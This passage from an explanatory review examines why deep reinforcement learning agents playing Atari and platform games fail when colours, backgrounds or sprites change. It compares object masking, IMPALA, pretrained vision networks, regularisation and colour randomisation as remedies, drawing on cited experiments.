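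The researchers then trained PPO agents on ten versions of each simulated control task. The agents improved on new versions of some tasks, such as balancing a pole, but not of others. For convolutional networks, the researchers turned the state into an 84-by-84-pixel image, with one half relevant and the other decorative. Three networks ranked in the same order on these artificial images as on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, so what makes one network better than another here can't depend on the look of a real video game.

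A further test showed the networks only the decorative half. No rule then works for all versions, so a network can succeed only by memorising each one. On a linear control task, the standard DQN network memorised 30 versions but not 50. A network designed for IMPALA memorised 2 but not 5, and a larger version of it couldn't memorise even 2. The DQN network, which memorised best, did worst of the three on new CoinRun levels. It also had the fewest weights, about 600,000 against 622,000 and 823,000, so size doesn't explain why it memorised more.

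### A visual change acts only through the agent's actions

Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, prove that a purely visual change can affect the result only by changing what the agent does in each state. Let $\xi$ stand for the visual settings and $O_\xi(o \mid s)$ for the probability that state $s$ produces picture $o$. A policy $\pi(a \mid o)$ responds to pictures, but combining it with the drawing of the picture gives a policy that responds to states:

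$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \sum_o \pi(a \mid o)\, O_\xi(o \mid s).$$

The proof follows one step of play. The state produces a picture, the picture produces an action, and the state and action together produce the next state and the reward. The picture has no other route to the future. Playing with $\pi$ under the settings $\xi$ therefore gives the same distribution of games as playing with $\pi_\xi$ in the underlying game, and the same expected score:

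$$J(\pi; \mathcal{M}_\xi) = J(\pi_\xi; \mathcal{M}).$$

The theorem covers agents that react only to the current picture. The same reasoning works for an agent with four stacked images or an LSTM layer if the state includes the earlier images or the contents of the memory. The theorem locates the fault but doesn't explain it, since all three explanations describe how $\pi_\xi$ comes to differ from the original policy. Researchers could measure this difference directly by taking states from a standard game, drawing each one in both styles, and counting how often the agent's choice changes.

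Cherepanov and colleagues built a platform game in which they can change one visual factor at a time. The player runs and jumps to the right and succeeds by covering 490 units of distance; a near-perfect run covers about 500. They trained PPO agents on individual colour images, with ten seeds for each of 34 pairs of training and test settings. The table shows some of the results as losses relative to the training settings.

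| Picture in training | Picture in the test | Loss of distance | Loss of success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black background | Purple background | 60% | 92% |
| Black background | Purple, lime and indigo backgrounds | 61% | 99% |
| Red, green and blue backgrounds | Purple, lime and indigo backgrounds | 2% | 19% |
| One background image | Another background image | 1% | 10% |
| Teal player | Pink player | 2% | 14% |
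| Player alone | Seven shapes identical to the player | 13% | 92% |
| Normal colours | All hues shifted by 180 degrees | 24% | 99% |

The most useful comparison is between the second and third rows, which have the same test backgrounds. Agents trained on three colours lost a fifth of their success, while agents trained only on black lost almost all of it. We would expect this if untrained features cause the failure. Training on a black background does not constrain the weights on the background pixels, whereas training on three colours pushes the agent to act independently of the background. Training on a photograph may help in the same way, because it contains many different brightness values.

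Atari agents usually failed when the object they controlled changed colour, but recolouring the player in this platform game did little harm. The game may depend less on finding the player, since a fixed rule of running right and jumping succeeds 59% of the time. Cherepanov and colleagues warn that their ranking of visual factors is specific to this game and this type of agent. They also record each agent's best result at any point in training, separately for each setting, so typical losses are probably larger than those in the table.

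### How a few errors ruin a score

With seven copies of the player on the screen, agents covered 13% less distance, but their success rate fell by 92%. Many runs must have ended just short of the goal. A score can similarly exaggerate a change in behaviour, and Breakout is an extreme case because a few missed balls end the game.

Suppose an agent returns each approaching ball with probability $q$ and has five balls to lose. It will make on average

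$$5 \times \frac{q}{1-q}$$

returns before the game ends. That comes to 495 returns at $q = 0.99$, 45 at $q = 0.9$ and only 5 at $q = 0.5$. An agent that still returns nine balls out of ten has already lost 91% of its returns.

Each return also takes many decisions. If the ball needs 40 decisions to come back and each one has a chance $\varepsilon$ of causing a miss, then the chance of returning it is $q = (1-\varepsilon)^{40}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the agent makes about 120 returns in a game, and with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ it makes 4. In the second case its score is close to that of random play, even though 98% of its decisions are still harmless. Real errors don't follow this formula exactly, because an agent can often correct a wrong move before the ball arrives. But a wrong move can also put the paddle somewhere it has rarely been, where the next decision is more likely to be wrong.

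The Breakout agent's scores of 0 to 3 with shapes in the background show that it missed almost every ball, but not that most of its decisions had changed. A small, steady bias toward moving the paddle to one side would be enough to cause those misses. In a game where individual mistakes matter less, such as Freeway, the same error rate would reduce the score by a much smaller share.

### What people know before they start

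People also have to learn which parts of a game matter, but they start with a good idea of which ones do. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this helps. They made a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door, then redrew it in ways that hid different kinds of information without changing the layout or the rules. A new group of 120 people played each version without instructions.

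| What the new picture hid | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| What each object is (plain blocks) | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Which blocks are objects at all (many dummy blocks) | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Where one can walk and climb (textures in the free space) | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same, and that similar things behave alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| All of these | 20 minutes | 40 |

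Some who played the last version remarked that they could solve it only by memorising it.

Dubey and colleagues then trained new agents on a smaller game with similar changes. The agents needed about 4 million actions to learn the game. Hiding what the objects were, which blocks were objects or where one could walk made no significant difference. The number of actions nearly doubled only when similar things no longer looked alike, which the researchers attributed to the network's convolutional layers. These averages include only training runs that succeeded, so they may understate the difficulty.

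These agents learned each version from scratch, so the experiment doesn't test how a trained agent copes with a new look. But it does show that an untrained network lacks expectations that people bring to the game. A person who sees a rectangle appear behind the ball in Breakout already expects scenery to be harmless and a paddle to remain a paddle in another colour. Training on images whose look never changes doesn't teach the network either of these things. If those images don't determine a weight's value, nothing pushes it towards a value that fits a person's understanding of the game.

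People's expectations can also mislead them. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues placed a princess in plain view and hid rewards elsewhere. All 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A player that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

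## Which agents withstand cosmetic changes better?

Agents that receive objects as plain boxes withstand cosmetic changes best. In Boxing, PPO agents given white boxes on a black background keep their score when the player's boxer turns red, while those given the usual greyscale screen do not. But the program that draws the boxes removes colour beforehand, so the agents never had to learn to ignore it. IMPALA and agents built on pretrained vision networks also lose less than ordinary agents in some games, but it is still unclear why.

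### Replacing the picture with boxes

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, call their method OCCAM (Object-Centric Attention via Masking). It changes only what the agent sees, and PPO then trains a convolutional network as usual. Each frame goes through four steps:

1. A program called OCAtari lists the objects on the screen and the position and size of a box around each one.
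2. OCCAM blanks out everything outside the boxes.
3. It fills the boxes according to one of the schemes in the table below.
4. The network receives the last four results as a stack.

| Input | What the agent receives | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Object masks | The objects' own pixels on a blank background | The background |
| Binary masks | A white box for every object | The background, and the objects' colours, details and types |
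| Class masks | A box in a fixed shade for each type of object | The background, and the objects' colours and details |
| Planes | White boxes, with a separate image for each type of object | The same as with class masks |

For comparison, other agents trained without images, using only a "semantic vector" that lists the objects' positions, sizes and other properties.

All these agents trained on the standard games for 40 million frames, with three training runs per input. The pixel-based PPO agents in the later HackAtari study by Blüml and colleagues had five times as much training, so the table also includes pixel-based agents from the OCCAM paper that trained for 40 million frames. Each cell gives the score on the standard game, then the score on the variant, both with sticky actions.

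| Variant | Pixels, 200 million frames | Pixels, 40 million | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, red player | 99 → −1 | 93 → 9 | 94 → 80 | 96 → 96 | 97 → 96 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 391 → 4 | 148 → 36 | 216 → 99 | 259 → 256 | 371 → 390 |
| River Raid, new colours | 16,186 → 368 | 7,888 → 414 | 7,948 → 7,638 | 7,958 → 7,850 | 7,990 → 8,042 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 31 → 25 | 31 → 23 | 33 → 23 | 33 → 33 | 33 → 33 |
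| Amidar, player as paint roller | 1,052 → 271 | 566 → 163 | 554 → 315 | 525 → 535 | 527 → 510 |
| Amidar, enemies as pigs | 1,052 → 1,313 | 566 → 555 | 554 → 384 | 525 → 513 | 527 → 108 |

The OCCAM paper describes the Boxing variant as a red player against a blue opponent. The later study mentions only the red player but reports the same mask scores, so its variant may also recolour the opponent.

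The masks don't seem to lower the agents' scores on the standard games. In River Raid, the masked agents score only half as much as the pixel-based agent trained on 200 million frames, but the pixel-based agent trained on 40 million frames does no better than they do. Longer training on pixels did not help agents withstand recolouring. The agents with more training scored higher on standard Boxing and Breakout but lower on the recoloured versions, although the two sets of agents may also differ in their networks.

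### Is it the object's colour or its surroundings?

Object masks remove the background but keep the objects' new colours, so they help to show whether the background or the objects caused the damage. In River Raid, the agents with object masks kept 96% of their score although the plane and its targets had changed colour, while the pixel-based agents lost nearly all of theirs. Most of the harm therefore probably came from the new colours of the river and its banks.

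Similarly, in Boxing, the agents with object masks saw the recoloured boxers on a blank background and still scored 80, so the new shade alone doesn't ruin an agent's play. This fits the earlier suspicion that the red boxer is hard to see against the mat in greyscale.

In Breakout, the background is already black, so object masks change the picture much less. When the paddle and ball turned red, agents with object masks lost 54% of their advantage over random play, while pixel-based agents with the same training lost 76%. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues describe the paddle in this variant as only a little redder than usual. In Freeway, object masks gave no protection against black cars. Removing the background helps when the background is part of the problem, but otherwise the agent still has to cope with the new colour.

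They also tested three sets of new colours in River Raid, with very different results:

| Agent (pixels) | Standard colours | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 9,423 | 245 | 260 | 6,350 |
| M-DQN | 8,401 | 898 | 835 | 5,136 |
| PPO | 7,888 | 414 | 494 | 5,542 |

All three algorithms failed with the same two colour sets and kept at least 60% of their score with the third. Something about the colours themselves must matter, because different agents would have failed on different sets if the collapse depended only on chance differences in training. The cause may be the contrast between the river and its banks in greyscale, but the paper doesn't give the colours' brightness values.

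### How much of the protection is built in?

For binary masks, all of it is. As Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, explain, OCAtari gets its information about objects from the emulator's memory. The mask is then a function $m(s)$ of the state of the game and doesn't depend on how the screen looks. If a variant changes only the picture, the agent chooses its actions from

$$\pi(a \mid m(s))$$

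both before and after the change. Its expected score can't change, whatever the network has learned. The small differences in the table, such as 259 and 256 in Breakout, are chance.

The tests with binary masks reveal little about the agent's ability to generalise. The method assumes that colour, texture and background are irrelevant, and that somebody has worked out in advance where each game stores its objects. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues used OCAtari in all their experiments, but they suggest that a general detector could supply the boxes instead, such as one that looks for movement or one trained to recognise objects in images. Such a detector would have to find the red boxer by itself, and it might fail just as the pixel-based agents did.

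How these agents cope with the rectangle that Gamrian and Goldberg added to Breakout would depend on the same assumption. OCAtari would presumably leave the rectangle out, because it isn't one of the game's objects, and OCCAM would then blank it out with the rest of the background. A detector that works from the image might instead give the rectangle its own box, which could look exactly like a brick to the agent.

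A masked agent can still fail after a change of sprite. In Amidar, when pigs replaced the usual enemies, the scores of agents with planes dropped from 527 to 108, while agents with binary or class masks kept their scores. One likely reason is that planes give each type of object its own image, and OCAtari treats pigs as a separate type. The pigs' image would then have been blank throughout training, so the agent would never have learned to respond to it, and the usual enemies' image would be blank in the test. Binary masks avoid this problem because they put all the objects into one image.

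### What the masked agents can't handle

Masks protect an agent when a game's appearance changes, but not reliably when objects move or behave differently. In tests by Blüml and colleagues, pixel-based PPO still won Boxing by 57 points after the two fighters swapped places, while agents with object masks lost by 53 and those with binary masks lost by 65. The results varied a lot between games, but masks clearly didn't help with these changes.

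Object and binary masks didn't help in Freeway either when all the cars were parked at the edge of the screen. Agents using them scored 0, compared with 33 on the standard game. Among the agents that used ordinary pixels, PPO also did badly, scoring 8, but C51 scored 39 and M-DQN scored 40.

Removing the background can also hide something the agent needs, as in River Raid, where the masks hide the river banks and flying into a bank destroys the plane. The masked agents still did well on the standard game, so they must have learned the river's course from experience or from where other objects appear. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues tested this by replacing the river with a straight one of constant width.

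| Agent | Standard river | Straight river |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, pixels | 9,423 | 12,373 |
| PPO, pixels | 7,888 | 8,104 |
| PPO, object masks | 7,948 | 2,909 |
| PPO, binary masks | 7,958 | 2,703 |
| PPO, planes | 7,990 | 2,883 |

A straight river is easier to fly along, and the agents that could see it did at least as well as before. The masked agents lost about two thirds of their score. The method had treated the banks as background, which pushed these agents towards memorising the river. The pixel-based agents didn't show this kind of brittleness here. The masks cause a similar problem in Ms. Pac-Man, where they hide the walls of the maze. Masked agents scored 4,200 to 6,200 points in the first maze, more than the 3,173 of pixel-based PPO, but no agent scored more than 550 in the second.

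Masks did help against the frozen opponent in Pong. The agents with planes scored 17 and those with object or binary masks scored 12, compared with −7 for pixel-based PPO. The agents with the semantic vector did worst, at −19, although they received the exact positions of the ball and both paddles, so knowing where the objects are evidently doesn't stop an agent from following the wrong one.

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues suggest that a convolutional network gives more weight to objects that are close together, such as a ball about to hit the agent's paddle, and that masks strengthen this tendency. The vector agents' input is a list of numbers, which doesn't represent closeness in this way. This explains the vector agents' failure better than the pixel-based agents' failure, because the pixel-based agents also have convolutional layers, and Pong's plain background leaves little for a mask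 to remove.

Some agents that work with objects handle changes in game behaviour better. SCoBots choose actions with decision trees that use relations between objects. In the HackAtari study, their performance fell by less than 30% on 9 of the 15 variants, and they had the smallest overall drop of any agent tested. They need even more human knowledge than masks do, because someone has to choose the concepts the trees can use.

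### Why does IMPALA lose less?

IMPALA was the only pixel-based agent in the HackAtari study whose average score on the variants stayed above human expert level. Most of its lead comes from changes to the game. Swapping the fighters in Boxing, for example, didn't lower its score. When the fish in Fishing Derby were on different sides, it scored 27, while four of the other five agents scored −84 or lower.

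IMPALA's results on purely visual changes are mixed. It did far better than the other agents in Breakout with a red paddle and ball, but it failed like the rest in Boxing and River Raid. When the player in Amidar became a paint roller, IMPALA kept a smaller share of its score than PPO did.

Blüml and colleagues suggest three causes, none of which they tested: IMPALA's correction for outdated copies of its network, its collection of experience on many machines, and its smoother policy updates. Elsewhere they argue that the choice of network matters more than the choice of algorithm, because IMPALA has a larger network than the others. According to the main text, all the other agents, including PPO, use the older network designed for DQN.

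The appendix contradicts the main text by describing the PPO agents' convolutional layers as IMPALA-style. If the appendix is correct, PPO had a similar network to IMPALA's and still scored only 4 in Breakout against IMPALA's 76, so the network can't explain the gap. If the main text is correct, IMPALA differs from PPO in both network and algorithm, and it is unclear from the scores which one caused the gap.

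Other studies suggest that either the network or the training algorithm could matter. In Song and colleagues' tests on CoinRun, IMPALA's networks did better than the DQN network. But when Beylier and colleagues gave PPO and DQN nearly the same network, the two still reacted differently to recoloured bricks.

The difference may also come from neither the algorithm nor the network, since the IMPALA agents came from a public collection and ran on different software. Even two sets of PPO agents can differ greatly. Those in the OCCAM paper scored 36 in Breakout with a red paddle and ball, nine times the score of those in the later study. To find the cause, researchers would have to train each algorithm with each network several times under the same conditions.

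IMPALA does not rely on an assumption about what is irrelevant, so its robustness, if real, would be more useful than that of the masks. So far, the evidence for robustness to cosmetic changes comes mostly from one variant of one game.

### Vision networks trained in advance

A network could also learn to see before it learns to play. Piccoli, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, gave a PPO agent four networks that had already learned to process Atari images. One separates moving objects from the background, two find key points on objects, and one summarises the state of the game. These networks stay frozen while the agent learns. A small additional network looks at the current frame and decides how much weight each of them should get:

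$$R = \sum_i w_i E_i,$$

where $E_i$ is the output of network $i$, converted to a common size, $w_i$ is its weight, and $R$ is what the rest of the agent receives.

Frozen networks were expected to be more robust because convolutional layers that learn together with the policy tend to specialise in the training game. The tests of this idea used HackAtari variants of Pong and Breakout. The Breakout variants covered all 25 combinations of five paddle colours and five brick colours.

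| Test | Ordinary PPO | PPO with frozen networks |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, standard game | 404 | 345 |
| Breakout, averages for each paddle or brick colour | 12 to 14 | 43 to 46 |
| Pong, frozen opponent | −12.6 | 13.6 |

With the frozen networks, the agent more than tripled its score in recoloured Breakout, but it still scored far lower than on the standard game. In Pong, it went from losing to winning.

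The Breakout scores are surprisingly similar across colours. One of the five paddle colours is black, and HackAtari's paddle option also recolours the ball. A black ball on a black background should be invisible to any agent, yet no paddle colour brought the average below 43. Perhaps HackAtari's black is slightly brighter than the background, or the paddle option didn't work as intended. If the choice of colour made no difference, something else about the test may have lowered both agents' scores. Testing the agents on the standard colours under the same conditions would show whether it did.

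Piccoli and colleagues trained these networks on a million frames of each game, collected by agents that moved at random. In Breakout, the agent at first scored only 100 on the standard game because random play rarely shows a wall with few bricks left. Adding frames from expert play raised the score to 345. When they instead used only Swin, a large, ready-made general-purpose image model, the agent scored −21 in standard Pong and 8 in standard Breakout. They think it did poorly because Atari screens are too different from the images Swin was trained on.

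The method assumes that moving objects and key points contain the information the agent needs, and that the pretraining frames cover the whole game. It doesn't assume that colour is irrelevant. The frames came from the standard game, so pretraining did no more than ordinary training to make the vision networks ignore colour, which may be why the agent still lost most of its Breakout score.

### Restraining the network

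A more general remedy is to keep the network's weights small. A weight penalty does this by shrinking every weight slightly at each learning step, unless the training data push it back up. For a pixel that is always black in training, the data never push, so with plain gradient descent the weight after $n$ steps is

$$w_n = (1 - \epsilon)^n\, w_0,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the fraction lost per step. If each step removes a millionth of the weight, five million steps leave $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, of its random starting value. This should reduce the harm from a new shape in an area that was always black. It does less for a recoloured paddle, because the agent needs the weights that respond to the paddle, and training keeps them large.

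*Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018) tested Atari agents trained with weight penalties and with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Neither method requires specifying in advance what is irrelevant. But the tests used the cartridges' official game modes, which change more than the picture, so the results don't show how much either method helps when only a colour changes.

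Blüml and colleagues mention another approach, which limits how fast a network's output can change with its input. In its simplest form, the agent's preference $u$ for one action over another must satisfy

$$|u(x) - u(x')| \le L\, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for any two images $x$ and $x'$. This assumes that small changes are irrelevant, with size measured over all pixels. In Breakout, that is the wrong measure. A shape that brightens 25 black pixels by 0.4 each changes the image by $\sqrt{25 \times 0.4^2} = 2$. Moving a one-pixel ball to any other place changes just two pixels by at most 1 each, for a total of at most $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$. A limit strict enough to guarantee that the shape never changes the agent's choice would therefore also make the agent ignore the ball.

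### Training with varied colours

Researchers can also vary the colours during training, so that the agent has to learn not to rely on them. This has worked well outside Atari. In the platform game built by Cherepanov and colleagues, training on three background colours prevented most of the failures on new colours.

JAXtari could make such training on Atari-like games much faster. For JAXtari, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues rewrote more than 45 games so that thousands of copies can run at once on a graphics processor. A PPO agent can train on pixels for 100 million steps in under an hour, and the program can change colours and sprites during training without slowing it down. They recommend training with these visual changes but did not test it.

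Ordinary PPO agents trained for 10 million steps on the standard versions of 15 of the rewritten games scored lower on most of the modified versions. In several games, a new sprite was enough to make the agent fail, even though the game played as before. This largely rules out HackAtari's way of overwriting the console's memory as the cause of the earlier failures. The overall results combine visual changes with rule changes, so they don't give an average loss for cosmetic changes alone.

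A designer who varies a game's colours during training has to decide which ones don't matter. In Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost's colour shows whether it is dangerous or can be eaten. An agent trained with random ghost colours would learn to ignore that signal, so the designer would have to vary the colours while keeping the two kinds of ghost distinct.
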